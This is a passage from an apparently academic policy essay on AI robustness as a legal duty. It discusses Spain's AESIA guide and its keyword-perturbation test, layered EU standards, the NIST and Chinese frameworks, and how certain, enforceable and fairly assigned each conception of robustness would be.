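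#### The Spanish guide

AESIA wrote its non-binding guide, last revised in December 2025, to help companies in the meantime. According to the guide, robustness is meant to preserve a system's accuracy throughout its lifecycle, especially on inputs within its domain that weren't in the training or validation data. A system should also detect when it is operating outside that domain and be able to stop safely.

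One of the guide's examples is a program that detects false reports. The developers want to be sure that single keywords don't determine the result, and especially that they don't cause the program to classify a true report as false. To test this, they take equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5% of the words in each with random words from a large Spanish vocabulary, and check how the classification changes.

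This test is practical, but it is a weak way to find a particular keyword. In an invented example, each report has 300 words, the vocabulary has 20,000, and the developers create 1,000 altered reports by replacing 15 words in each with random ones. There is about a 47% chance that a given keyword is never inserted. Replacing 15 words can also change a report's meaning, in which case perhaps its classification should change too. A better test would include words suspected of having too much influence, and a person would check that the altered reports keep their meaning.

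#### Layered standards

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can be enough, and they point to a tension in what EU bodies have asked for. The Joint Research Centre wants a few requirements that apply across sectors but are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". In its request, the Commission also calls for general standards, but it allows for specifications by sector and use, and asks for at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them.

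They propose several layers, starting with general standards that would set shared terms and principles. Standards for each sector would list the changes that systems in that sector are likely to face at each stage from design to use, along with suitable tests. A repository run by the standards organisations would collect good practice, benchmarks and lessons from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can try out systems. Providers could propose new methods for the repository between official updates.

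This would help the X-ray supplier. A medical-imaging standard could require suppliers to test on portable machines and report the rejection rate, which would be hard to require in a standard that also covers recruitment software. The main difficulty is time, since the standards organisations are already late with the general layer. The repository could also give companies too much influence, because they have a reason to propose tests that their own systems pass. Its contents would be only informative, so following them would not give a company the presumption of conformity.

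The Omnibus takes a step in this direction by requiring the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and sector-specific product laws. It also moves AI in machinery under the machinery rules, and lets the Commission limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for other products whose own laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. Medical-device requirements may therefore have replaced some of those in Article 15 by the time it applies to the X-ray system.

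### American and Chinese frameworks

The definition of robustness in NIST's 2023 risk-management framework is close to the stable-performance conception, apart from a clause about minimising harm in unexpected settings. Like the AI Act, the framework places adversarial examples and data poisoning under security. It is voluntary, so the X-ray supplier could follow all, part or none of it unless a customer's contract or another law required it. NIST can therefore use a loose definition with little consequence, since nobody faces a fine for misreading it.

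China's AI Safety Governance Framework is also guidance. A national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards issued it in September 2024 and published version 2.0 a year later. The 2024 version describes poor robustness as a weakness of large, complex models, which can make errors when their environment changes or someone maliciously interferes with them. This description covers both faults and attacks, as the EU's White Paper did, but the framework also lists adversarial attacks and insufficient explainability as separate risks. Version 2.0 puts wider effects on society in a separate category of risks that follow from the use of AI. Neither the American nor the Chinese framework includes social well-being in the definition of robustness.

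### The three conceptions as legal duties

A legal duty should be clear enough that companies know what they must do and authorities can prove a breach. It should also cover the harm that prompted it and fall on someone who can prevent that harm.

| Conception | Certainty | Enforceability | Harm covered | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable performance | High once a standard fixes the target, modifiers and tolerance; low until then | An authority can repeat the test | Harm from a drop in performance | The provider |
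| In use | Moderate, because workplaces differ | Inspectors can check logs, staffing and monitoring | Also harm from misread outputs and missing safeguards | The provider and the deployer |
| Social well-being | Low, without an agreed measure or baseline | An authority has to show that the system caused the loss | The widest range | Unclear when several systems and organisations contribute |

Certainty matters because breaches can be expensive. Once the high-risk requirements apply, authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Such a fine would be hard to justify for failing to be "socially robust" when two reasonable auditors could disagree about whether the company had failed. The same objection currently applies, to some extent, to "appropriate" robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that most providers are allowed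 to assess their own compliance, so the first outsider to question a threshold will often be an authority investigating a system already in use.

Legislators can make a vague duty more certain by turning it into a process. Article 27 does this for fundamental rights by requiring public bodies to carry out an assessment, which an authority can easily check. This also changes what the duty protects. The authority can penalise a body for skipping the assessment, but a body that records a serious risk and uses the system anyway has done most of what Article 27 itself requires.

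Dividing responsibility also lets each party blame the other. At the invented hospital, the supplier can say that it gave instructions for someone to read the rejected images, and the hospital can answer that nobody warned it to expect rejections for 40% of the patients in group B. Each may have met most of its duties, and neither has a duty to make sure that a fixed share of patients gets a diagnosis. Legislators could reduce this problem without widening the meaning of robustness. They could require the supplier to state each group's expected rejection rate alongside the detection rate, and the hospital to name the person who reads the rejected images.
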